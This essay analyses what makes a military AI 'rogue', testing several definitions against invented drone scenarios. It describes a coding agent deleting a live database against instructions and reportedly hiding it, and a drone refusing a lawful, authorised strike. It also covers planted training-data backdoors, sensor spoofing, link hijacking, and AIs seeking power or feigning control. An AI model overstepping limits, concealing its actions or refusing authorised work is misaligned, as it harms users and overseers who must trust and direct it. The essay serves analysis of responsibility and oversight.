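# When a Military AI System Counts as "Rogue": Intended Behaviour, Enemy Interference and Responsibility

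## How autonomous weapons are given their goals

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Warships have long carried guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a crew would be too slow, and Israel's Harpy drone has hunted radar stations since the early 1990s. Artificial intelligence now lets small, cheap drones recognise vehicles and people, and armies at war have begun to let them attack with no operator in control.

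Whether an autonomous weapon counts as "rogue" when it destroys something it should have spared depends on what goal it had and who set that goal. Ministers, lawyers, buyers, engineers and commanders each set part of the goal, often years apart and without ever meeting. They are all goal-setters, a term for any person or body whose orders, training choices, contract terms or rules determine what the system should do.

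### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that chooses a target and applies force to it without human intervention. As the ICRC describes it, a person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors' readings of heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Autonomy in other functions does not count, so the definition excludes a drone that only navigates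 by itself and a missile that locks on to a target a soldier has already picked.

A remotely piloted drone is at the other end of the scale. People fly it, watch through its camera, identify the target and trigger the strike. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, count three to six people involved when one drone hits one target in Ukraine, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack.

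Other weapons fall between these extremes, with the operator and the machine sharing the work. US policy, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), classifies them by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop", attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, as a guided missile does when a pilot fires it at a chosen aircraft. An operator-supervised weapon, with a human "on the loop", selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop the attack. When the human is "out of the loop", nobody needs to watch. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it selects its own targets, and according to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in service have a supervisor who can intervene.

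The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is blurred in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone sold by the American firm Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, so the same aircraft is semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its owners choose to run it. The article also describes a problem with the phrase "specific target group", which the Pentagon illustrates with a particular formation of enemy tanks. If a swarm of drones sets off towards such a formation and the tanks scatter to find cover before it arrives, the policy leaves open whether the drones may hunt them one by one. A class as wide as "any armoured vehicle" is probably too broad to be a specific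 group, which would make a drone that searches for armoured vehicles in general an autonomous weapon, even though a human wrote the description.

The UN's expert group on these weapons reached a similar view. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not exclude a weapon from the category just because a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a final text in September 2026, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post, says that American and Russian negotiators had first removed several safeguards, including a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike. In November the states gave themselves two more years to develop a pact, and Yeni Şafak's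 *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they left open whether it will be binding. So for now, no treaty on autonomous weapons prescribes a level of human involvement.

### From a political decision to a launch

An autonomous weapon's goal originates in political guidance. In NATO's targeting procedure, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), this guidance determines which sets of targets the armed forces may consider. Staff then locate possible targets, assemble what they know about each, test the intelligence, confirm that the object is a lawful military objective, and rank the targets that remain. Immediately before the attack, the unit on the spot must confirm that its target is the one the staff approved. Forces must also follow rules of engagement, which are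 orders on when, where and against whom they may open fire, and which are often stricter than the law requires. A soldier can apply these rules at the last moment, but an autonomous weapon can apply only what somebody has already turned into software or settings.

The process starts with procurement, when a defence ministry specifies what the weapon should recognise, how reliably and in what surroundings, and a company signs a contract to deliver it. Just Security warns that contractors will often describe a product in whatever terms win the contract. Makers may also set conditions. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. For the weapons that US policy covers, three senior officials must give approval before formal development and three before the weapon enters service, though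 the deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

Engineers then have two ways to put the goal into the machine. The first is to write it as a rule. The Harpy, for example, circles over an area and compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars. It dives on a match and breaks off if the radar goes silent. A person put every entry into that library, and another person can read the list and remove one.

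The other way is to train the behaviour. For image recognition the engineers collect many pictures and label each one ("armoured vehicle", "lorry", "ambulance"). A neural network, which is a long calculation with up to millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, takes in a picture and gives each label a probability. Training needs a single measure of how badly the network is doing, the training objective, and a common choice is

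$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ pictures, $y_i$ is the label a person gave it, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to that label. A picture adds about 0.1 to the sum if the network assigns the right label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. A computer works out which small change in the parameters would lower $L$, makes the change, and repeats this many times. If designers also want the machine to choose actions, such as which route to take or when to attack, they often train it in a simulator and replace the labels with a score for its results.

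The formula doesn't include a definition of an armoured vehicle or the legal protection of ambulances. Both have to come from the pictures and labels, and training will favour any feature of the pictures that lowers $L$, whether or not a soldier would think it relevant. Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, uses features of this sort. It compares its camera images with characteristics of target types that it learned before the strike, and uses those characteristics in place of the ones that matter in law.

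In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe trained systems as brittle. Their performance can drop sharply outside the conditions of the training data, even where a human would see no important difference, so a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They add that if engineers keep adjusting a system until it does well in one test setting, it can get worse in settings that its training data covered but nobody tested. Engineers can usually look up why a weapon that follows written rules fired, but there may be no readable reason when a trained network fires, so they have to rely more on testing.

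The network gives only a probability that an object is a target, so someone must also set the threshold above which the drone attacks. Suppose testers show the software 1,000 pictures of ambulances. At a threshold of 0.90, it mistakes five of them for armoured vehicles. At 0.97, it mistakes only one, but then it also misses a fifth of the real armoured vehicles. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore judging how much risk to ambulances is acceptable in order to destroy armoured vehicles, as well as making a technical choice. The error rate applies to each ambulance the drone encounters. At the 0.90 threshold, if errors are independent, a drone that passes twenty ambulances has a nearly 10 per cent chance of attacking at least one.

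The commander acts last, choosing the target types, the area, the length of the mission and the number of attacks the weapon may make, and then launching it. Specialists disagree about how much of the legal checking the commander can finish by then. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, because no human judgement enters afterwards. In its view, the commander must therefore make sure beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time, which is feasible only under tight limits. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target concerns a particular object, and at activation there is no such object to check yet. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. On this argument, the machine must do part of the checking, and if the law forbade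 that, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw. Sari seems right about what the machine does, but the ICRC's demand on the commander still largely holds, because a commander who cannot know which vehicle will match the target profile can still find out what kinds of vehicle might.

### Systems that stop learning and systems that do not

Training can end before the weapon leaves the factory or continue afterwards. In a frozen system, the parameters don't change after training ends. The same picture gets the same score on the fiftieth mission as on the first, so the test results still apply as long as the surroundings resemble those in the test. Most AI systems are frozen, as the researcher Ayeza Areej explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*.

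Some systems continue to adjust their parameters in use, based on the data they gather. This might help a weapon cope with a new kind of camouflage. But after a few weeks it is no longer quite the weapon that the testers approved, and an enemy who knows how it learns can mislead it by staging what it sees. Such weapons do not seem to be in use yet. Areej discusses attacks in Ukraine in the summer of 2026 in which drones apparently chose targets without a link to an operator, and points out that none of them involved a weapon adapting to battlefield data.

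Governments and lawyers are already wary of weapons that can change after testing. US policy requires a weapon to be tested again if machine learning changes the way it operates. The UN experts' draft of December 2025 asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The ICRC goes further and considers a weapon whose functioning can change during an attack likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful under existing law. Much real updating would fall between a fixed system and one that changes during an attack. Engineers would collect footage from recent missions, retrain the network at a base and send out a new frozen version. Test results from the old version do not automatically apply to it.

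### One mission in seven versions

Lawyers and officers often test their views on invented missions. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) catalogued such missions for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*. They left out legal conclusions because they wanted to support analysis by states. The following mission is also invented and comes without conclusions.

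A commander sends a drone with onboard target recognition to destroy armoured vehicles inside a marked area. The drone's software is fixed. Nobody approves individual targets, but the unit can redirect or recall the drone by radio. The drone hits an ambulance. Six versions of this case differ only in how the drone came to hit the ambulance, and the seventh involves no ambulance.

- *Ordered.* The commander put ambulances on the target list. The drone recognises the ambulance correctly and strikes it.
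- *Known-error.* The software takes the ambulance for an armoured vehicle. Testers had measured how often this happens, at five in 1,000, and the figure stood in the documents that came with the drone.
- *Learned-shortcut.* In the training pictures nearly all vehicles driving in convoy were armoured, and nearly all vehicles on their own were civilian. Training taught the system to attack vehicles in convoy, a goal that nobody wanted and that no test brought to light. The ambulance is driving in a convoy.
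- *Deceived.* The enemy feeds false signals to the drone's sensors and navigation. In the picture that the drone builds from them, an ambulance outside the marked area appears as an armoured vehicle inside it.
- *Planted-fault.* Before delivery, someone tampered with the training data so that the software treats any vehicle with a certain painted sign as armoured. The ambulance carries the sign.
- *Taken-over.* The enemy breaks into the radio link and steers the drone into the ambulance.
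- *Refusing.* The company that made the software trained it to break off whenever it detects people on foot near a target. The drone finds an armoured vehicle inside the marked area with enemy soldiers standing beside it and no civilians nearby. An attack would be lawful and within the commander's orders. The drone breaks off.

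## What people mean by a "rogue" AI system

Researchers, legislators and security companies mean at least four different things when they call an AI system "rogue". Some mean that the system could do enormous damage, others that its goals conflict with people's goals, and others that it has exceeded its permissions. People who defend computer networks use the word most loosely and include systems that an attacker has broken into. Few of these definitions were written with a drone that hits an ambulance in mind, so they need some adjusting to fit the seven versions.

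### Four kinds of definition

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. A system can meet this definition before it has done anything, and whether or not its makers intend the harm. In Bengio's simplest scenario, a few people who want to kill millions build such a system on purpose, and it would count as rogue while doing exactly what they asked. He thinks people might also build one unwittingly. For example, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure might interpret its instructions differently from the way humans do and come to treat the enemy's population as an obstacle. Bengio treats an AI's goals as a reason to expect harm, arguing that an AI cleverer than all humans is potentially rogue unless its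 goals reliably include human well-being, since its power could turn a slight mismatch in goals into a large disaster.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) explains rogue AI mainly through the system's goals. It lists rogue AIs as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, a competitive race and accidents in organisations. It calls the cause of this risk "internal" because the trouble comes from the system itself. People lose control of machines more intelligent than they are, and the machines pursue flawed objectives to an extreme, drift towards new goals, seek power, or appear to be under control when they are not. Deliberately releasing such a system counts as malicious use.

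Any definition of this kind has to specify whose goals or interests count. MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database of several hundred AI risks, describes misaligned systems as ones that act against ethical standards or human goals or values, "especially the goals of designers or users". Under this wording, a system whose designer or user has an unethical goal could be called misaligned whether it pursues that goal or acts against it.

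Other definitions depend mainly on what the system was permitted to do. The clearest example is in a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, although it defines "loss of control" rather than "rogue". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition in full. The definition covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, deviates from rules set by its human designers or operators, alters its safety constraints without authorisation, operates beyond the scope those people intended, or pursues goals different from the ones they intended. Judging a system's goals requires some theory of what they were, but an investigator can check much of the rest against records such as a target list, a map or a log of radio commands. How useful that check is depends on how good the rules are, though,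 and the bill's phrase "designers or operators" gives no guidance for cases where the two disagree.

The security usage developed around AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of ten risks for such agents, the last of which is "Rogue Agents". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes this entry in terms of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which suggests that the trouble begins in the agent. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides from a month later (Sotiropoulos, 2026), words the entry as "compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals" and adds that they may collude, copy themselves or act as insider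 threats. According to the slides, an agent can get into this state through gradual drift, tampered components, or repeated "injections", instructions an attacker hides in text that the agent reads.

OWASP has a separate entry, Agent Goal Hijack, for the attack itself, in which planted text turns an agent towards somebody else's objective. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson for software developers, explains that the rogue entry is about how the agent behaves once it has lost its integrity. Snyk warns that each of the agent's actions may look reasonable, so a rule that checks one action at a time can miss the harmful pattern.

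Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Sapien*, apply the word "rogue" to actions instead of agents. A rogue action is a use of a software tool that diverges from what the user intended. For example, a payment is right if the user asked the agent to refund the person who sent money last week, but the same payment is rogue if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox. An attacker may or may not have caused the divergence. In one of their examples, a web-browsing agent failed to find a page, so it collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

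The security software company Trend Micro defines rogue AI as systems that act against the interests of their creators, their users or humanity in general, and divides them into three types by cause. A malicious rogue is an AI that an attacker installs on someone else's computers. It does what its designer wanted, so it is rogue only from the point of view of the people it harms. An accidental rogue, such as a chatbot that makes things up, results from human error or the limits of the technology. A subverted rogue is someone's existing system that an attacker has turned to his own purposes.

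Kranz, in *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI*, objects that companies selling protection should not define the threat, because they profit from exaggerating it. This is a fair warning about the company's tone, but it doesn't show that the three types are badly defined. The security usage is also broad for a more innocent reason. A network defender has to contain a misbehaving agent whether an attacker compromised it or its makers trained it badly, and can work out the cause afterwards, whereas an inquiry into the deaths of an ambulance crew has to establish the cause.

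### Loss of control

Official reports tend to use the term "loss of control" rather than "rogue". The International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by a large international group of experts under Bengio, defined it as AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and separates them from present-day systems that sometimes act against the intentions of developers or users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. It covers people passively ceding control as well as systems undermining it, and adds that humans might cause the loss of control by deliberately releasing highly independent systems.

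The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database although its user had told it not to change anything. This fits the European wording because nobody could reliably direct the system, but it doesn't fit the 2025 report's definition because people regained control easily.

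Stix and colleagues propose sorting such events by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. Their mildest grade, "deviation", ends at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from an American assessment of national risks. A drone strike on one ambulance would be a deviation in all six versions that include such a strike. This is a reasonable way to rank emergencies, but it doesn't distinguish a drone that followed its instructions from one that didn't.

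In the drone example, "loss of control" and "rogue" do not always apply to the same versions. In the taken-over version, the unit has lost control of its drone to the enemy, so the drone is not "outside of anyone's control". Yet Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in US defence documents can mean an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, as happens here. In the learned-shortcut version, the unit never loses control in the sense of the 2025 report, since it can recall the drone by radio as soon as anyone notices the problem.

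People can also lose control of AI systems that follow orders. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust in them. An army could lose control in this way if it let drones choose all its targets because its enemy did so. Part of the trouble, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, is that people who write about losing control often do not define what it means to have it.

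*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written partly by staff of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a rogue AI outside human control as a possible new kind of threat actor. Its motives would differ from those of states or terrorists, and it would perhaps be impossible to deter. Such an AI would be more like a hostile power than a soldier who disobeys orders.

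### Rogue soldiers and rogue units

In ordinary speech, a rogue soldier is one who, on his own initiative, has gone against what his superiors ordered or allowed. When any part of this is missing, people use another word. An armed civilian who shoots a stranger is a murderer. A soldier who kills prisoners because his captain told him to is a criminal, but he hasn't gone rogue. A soldier who fires on his own side's lorry in fog has made a mistake, and if he acts on a forged order, the enemy has duped him. A man who joined the army to work for the other side is an infiltrator.

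The same act can be obedient at one level of command and rogue at another. When a colonel stops taking orders from headquarters and leads his battalion into a war of his own, people call it a rogue unit, although each soldier in it may be doing exactly as the colonel says. Similarly, if the army forbids attacks on ambulances and a commander puts them on a drone's target list anyway, the word "rogue" fits the commander better than the drone.

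Some writers also require malice. Entrepreneur's *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing*, a business article, suggests that a rogue agent "in the true sense" has malicious intent beforehand, which AI systems may lack. This seems too narrow even for people. Newspapers call a bank employee who secretly bets beyond his limits a rogue trader even if he hoped to make money for the bank, and a soldier can break his orders out of pity. Initiative matters more than malice, but it is also the part of the idea that applies least well to a machine. A soldier who goes rogue understands the order and decides to disobey it. The drone in the learned-shortcut version attacks vehicles in convoy because its training shaped it that way, without weighing the commander's order and rejecting it.

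### The definitions applied to the drone

These definitions have to be scaled down somewhat to apply to one small aircraft, but the harm column in the table below keeps Bengio's threshold as he wrote it. The test for interests is whether the system has goals of its own that conflict with those of the people who built it or use it. This drops the assumption of Hendrycks and colleagues that the machine is more intelligent than humans. The boundaries column follows the Senate bill on instructions, rules and scope, and is based on what happened rather than what the sensors registered. "Mostly yes" in the security column means that Trend Micro's types cover the case but OWASP's entry probably does not.

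| Version | Harm | Interests | Boundaries | Security usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | No | No | No | No |
| Known-error | No | No | Unclear | Mostly yes |
| Learned-shortcut | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceived | No | No | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Planted-fault | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Taken-over | No | No | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Refusing | No | Depends on whose goals | Depends on whose rules | No |

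The harm column is all "no" because one drone cannot endanger a large fraction of humanity. Lowering the threshold to cover any autonomous system that could kill a dozen people would make all seven drones rogue, including the one that breaks off its attack, because they all carry the same explosive. A definition based on capacity may help a government decide which systems nobody should build, but it cannot help an investigator find out what went wrong with one of them.

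The ordered version is also not rogue under any column, though it is the most plainly wicked of the seven. The drone recognised an ambulance and hit it because a human had put ambulances on the list. Wording as broad as Trend Micro's "humanity in general", or the ethical standards in MIT's description, might still cover this drone. But then any weapon in the hands of a war criminal, even a rifle, would count as rogue.

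People disagree about the known-error version depending on whether they look at the single strike or the specification. The commander authorised attacks on armoured vehicles, so the strike on an ambulance was outside the target list. But the ministry had accepted a weapon with a documented error rate of five in 1,000, so an occasional strike like this was within what it had agreed to. Among security sources, Trend Micro's accidental type includes faults caused by the limits of the technology, and Tiffany and colleagues count an agent's misreading of a tool's output among the ordinary sources of rogue actions. OWASP's entry, however, requires an agent that has become misaligned or compromised, and this drone has not changed since it passed its tests.

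The deceived drone is also working properly. Its goal is still to destroy armoured vehicles inside the marked area, and according to its sensor data, it did so. The answer under boundaries is "yes" because it actually struck a protected vehicle outside the area. If the test were whether the drone followed its rules given the information it had, the answer would be "no". The Senate bill doesn't specify which test applies. In the taken-over version, the target-recognition software did nothing, and the "yes" depends on counting the aircraft and its radio link as part of "the system".

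Whether the refusing drone is rogue in the senses based on interests and boundaries depends on whom one asks. It disobeyed the commander's orders but did exactly what the company had trained it to do, and it is disputed which of them has the better claim to set its limits. The security usage does not cover this drone, because the drone takes no action. Tiffany and colleagues make this distinction in their software, which blocks unauthorised tool use but does not intervene when an agent stops work or refuses a task.

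The learned-shortcut version is the only one in which the drone clearly counts as rogue by all three definitions (interests, boundaries and security). Training gave it an unwanted goal, that goal led it to hit something the commander had not authorised, and there was no attacker.

### A stricter definition, and where it fails

The comparison with soldiers suggests a narrower definition with three conditions: an authority has set what the system should do, the system departs from that, and the source of the departure lies in the system. The third condition stands in for the soldier's own initiative.

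This definition handles several versions well. The ordered drone does not depart from what its commander set. It does depart from the army's rules, if those are taken as the authority instead, but the source of that departure is the commander. In the deceived version the source is the spoofed signals, and in the taken-over version it is the enemy's radio commands, so neither drone is rogue. The learned-shortcut drone meets all three conditions, so it is rogue. The definition also excludes Bengio's purpose-built killer and Trend Micro's malicious type, because they do what their builders want. A machine designed for mass murder is its builder's weapon, so the builder deserves the harsh name, even if it seems odd not to call the machine rogue.

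The known-error version is the first difficulty. The commander wanted armoured vehicles, the drone hit an ambulance, and the mistake arose in the drone's own software, so all three conditions seem to hold. By the same reasoning, a shell that falls short because of a faulty fuse would be rogue. One can repair this by treating the accepted error rate as part of what the authority set. Then a single strike doesn't count as a departure, and only a pattern does. Suppose the unit's drones encounter 200 ambulances over several months. At five errors in 1,000, one strike on an ambulance would be the expected number. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more strikes is

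$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{200}{k}\,(0.005)^k\,(0.995)^{200-k} \approx 0.004$$

or about four in 1,000. Five strikes would therefore be good evidence that the drones no longer matched their documents, or never had. After the repair, however, nobody can tell from one destroyed ambulance whether the drone that hit it was rogue.

The planted-fault version is a more serious problem because the third condition is ambiguous there. When the drone strikes, the enemy is sending no signal and touching no control. The fault is already in the network's parameters, which have not changed since delivery and which give "armoured vehicle" a high probability when an ambulance drives past with a painted sign on it. If "lies in the system" refers to where the cause is when the drone fires, this drone is rogue. Most people would resist that conclusion, since the drone is doing what an outsider arranged for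 it to do.

If the condition traced every fault back to its origin, no system would ever count as rogue, because a network gets what it has learned from its data and its designers' choices. The planted fault comes from the tamperer, but the learned shortcut also comes from outside the drone, from the pictures that engineers collected. Both faults arise through the same mechanism, because training exploits a painted sign as readily as a convoy if it helps to predict the label. A saboteur could produce the same network as in the learned-shortcut version without any false labels, by supplying only pictures in which armoured vehicles drive in convoy and civilian ones drive alone.

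A compromise is to call a system rogue only if nobody meant it to behave as it did. The drone that learned a shortcut is then rogue. The drone with the planted fault is not, because the tamperer intended its behaviour, and neither is the refusing drone, because the company wanted it to break off. This test matches the way people distinguish a rogue soldier from an infiltrator, and it is probably the best version of the strict definition. One drawback is that the verdict no longer depends on the machine alone. Two drones with identical parameters can get different verdicts if a saboteur picked the pictures for one and a hurried engineer picked the same pictures for the other. Another drawback is that investigators who recover only the wreck and its software cannot tell whether the drone was rogue. They also need evidence about the people in the supply chain, some of whom they may never identify.

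The other problem is that a tampered system may not do what the tamperer intended either. He might train the software to attack vehicles with a red diamond painted on them, and the network might also respond to the red cross on an ambulance. Neither he nor the buyer would want that strike, so under the compromise the drone would be rogue after all, relative to both of their intentions.

### The objection that the word shifts blame

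Critics object, more basically, that "rogue" makes a machine sound like a person with a will of its own, and so draws attention away from the people who built it, bought it and switched it on. In the best-known case in the security literature, a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, although its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. OWASP's slides use this as the example of a rogue agent and quote the chief executive's remark that the agent "hid it and lied about it". That description makes the agent sound like a dishonest employee, and leaves out that somebody gave it the power to delete a live database and relied on an instruction to stop it from using that power.

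In *The Agent Incident Registry*, however, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) write that "agent failures are system failures", because the model's behaviour does damage only in combination with passwords, tools, untrusted text and the authority that people have delegated to it. The same is true of the drone. A headline about a rogue drone that destroyed an ambulance would leave out the ministry that set the attack threshold, the testers who never tried convoys, and the commander who chose an area with ambulances in it.

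One argument for the term is that people need a word for behaviour that no human intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours training will produce. It gives the example of an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, an output that "no one intended". Anthropic's "constitution", which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, warns that the model's behaviour might not always reflect these ideals. Kumar and colleagues catalogued 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents and found 92 failures in which no adversary supplied the trigger, 87 of which did real harm. The catalogue cannot show how often agents fail, since it contains only disclosed events, and the absence of an attacker does not prove that nobody made a careless decision. But it does show that a search for someone who wanted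 the result will often fail.

Both sides can be right, because people can be responsible for behaviour they didn't write. Nobody wrote the convoy rule into the drone, but people chose the pictures, decided how many tests were enough and signed the approval. They can be at fault for a result they never intended, as a driver who falls asleep can be. Some philosophers argue that a responsibility gap remains, meaning that a machine can do a wrong for which no human can fairly answer. Calling a system "rogue" doesn't show that such a gap exists. At most it means that nobody intended what the machine did, and an investigator who uses the word still has to find out who could have prevented it.

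## Whose intentions a military system is measured against

An engineer who calls a drone rogue may be comparing its behaviour with what training was supposed to produce. A commander compares it with the order, and a prosecutor with the law. They can judge the same strike differently without any of them being wrong, because the people who set a weapon's goals do not always agree. A claim that a drone "departed from its goals" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says who set them.

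### Five goal-setters and one drone

The law has the highest authority and is the least detailed. Treaties and national statutes protect ambulances carrying the wounded and permit attacks on armoured vehicles, but they almost never require an attack. The drone that refuses to attack an armoured vehicle therefore does not break the laws of war.

Military command (the ministry and senior staff) permits less than the law does. Its rules of engagement might forbid any strike within 300 metres of a hospital, even on a tank that a soldier could lawfully destroy. A drone that destroys the tank anyway violates those rules but not the law.

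The intentions of the commander on the spot are even more specific, but some of what the commander wants is never communicated to the drone. Suppose the marked area contains an armoured vehicle that the commander's own side captured that morning, and the drone destroys it. The strike was within the order, but the commander would have badly wanted to prevent it.

The operator loads the mission and watches the radio link. In a small unit the operator is often the commander, but when it is somebody else, the operator's actions can also diverge from what the commander intended. An operator who swaps two digits of a grid reference sends the drone to the wrong field, where it destroys vehicles that nobody authorised it to attack. The drone followed the operator's input exactly, but nobody, including the operator, intended the result.

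The developer has the most direct access to the machine, even though it has the weakest claim to choose an army's targets. Its choice of training images and objective shapes how the drone behaves on every mission, while a commander can only pick among the settings the developer has built.

The table applies these five measures to three versions of the mission. It assumes that the army's own rules protect ambulances, that the operator wants what the commander wants, and that the developer meant the drone to attack whatever is on its target list, except where the limit the developer trained into the refusing drone applies. The row for the law shows only whether the result matches what the law protects or permits, not whether anyone broke the law.

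| Measured against | Ordered | Learned-shortcut | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Departs | Departs | Complies |
| Military command | Departs | Departs | Departs |
| Commander on the spot | Complies | Departs | Departs |
| Operator | Complies | Departs | Departs |
| Developer | Complies | Departs | Complies |

The learned-shortcut drone departs from everyone's intentions, so it was the easy case for the definitions of "rogue". The other two columns are mixed. The ordered drone acts as the people nearest to it intend, but against the intentions of the more distant authorities that outrank them. The refusing drone acts as its maker intends, but against the intentions of the whole chain of command, though it does nothing unlawful.

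The table also relies on each goal-setter having a settled intention, and often none exists. In TASRA, a 2023 taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell point out that a system built by a scattered group of people, none of whom answers for the whole, may have no single creator's intent to compare it with. This can easily happen with a military drone. One firm might supply the camera, another might train the recognition network on pictures that a third collected, and the ministry might write a specification that the first firm never sees. If the drone then meets an armoured vehicle carrying wounded soldiers under a red cross, its makers may have had no intention about what it should do, because none of them ever considered the case.

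The law binds the ministry, the ministry binds the commander, and the commander directs the operator, so when two of them conflict, the higher one should prevail. The developer is a supplier outside this chain of command, and its wishes count only so far as the ministry has accepted them, in a contract or by buying a product with a known limit. That last condition became the subject of a lawsuit in 2026.

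### What US policy counts as unintended

US policy measures autonomous weapons against the intentions of the people who use them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects that "human operators did not intend" as targets. The 2023 revision dropped the requirement of damage and added commanders, so the definition now covers force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" as targets. A missile that explodes harmlessly next to an ambulance now fits the definition. Both versions also include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

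By this measure the strike in the ordered version is not an unintended engagement, because the commander wanted the drone to hit the ambulance. The clause on collateral damage does not change this, since the ambulance was the target. A Pentagon office that counted unintended engagements to judge how safe its drones were would leave this strike out. The directive covers the strike elsewhere, by requiring everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war. It is reasonable to place that duty on people, but it means that a low count of unintended engagements is not evidence of lawful conduct.

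The wording is also ambiguous when the commander and operator intend different things. Suppose the commander adds ambulances to the target list without telling the operator who launches the drone, and the drone strikes one. The phrase "commanders or operators did not intend" could mean that neither intended the strike, in which case this strike would not count as unintended, or that at least one did not, in which case it would. The first reading is more natural. Elsewhere the directive refers to "commander and operator intentions" as if the two always coincided.

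The refusing drone uses no force, so it cannot cause an unintended engagement. It may still be a "failure", which the Department of Defense defines to include a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". It performed as the company designed it but not as the commander intended, so it failed if missing either standard is enough. The 2023 version adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets". A drone that avoids every mistake by declining to attack would not satisfy this policy, but the known-error drone might.

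The definition of failure lists causes including human error, malfunctions, software coding errors, enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The 2012 list was almost the same. Because the list covers both programmers' mistakes and enemy operations, the definition, like the security usage of "rogue", helps people who have to prevent the harm but not an investigator who has to assign blame. Under this definition, the known-error, learned-shortcut, deceived, planted-fault and taken-over versions are all failures that led to unintended engagements.

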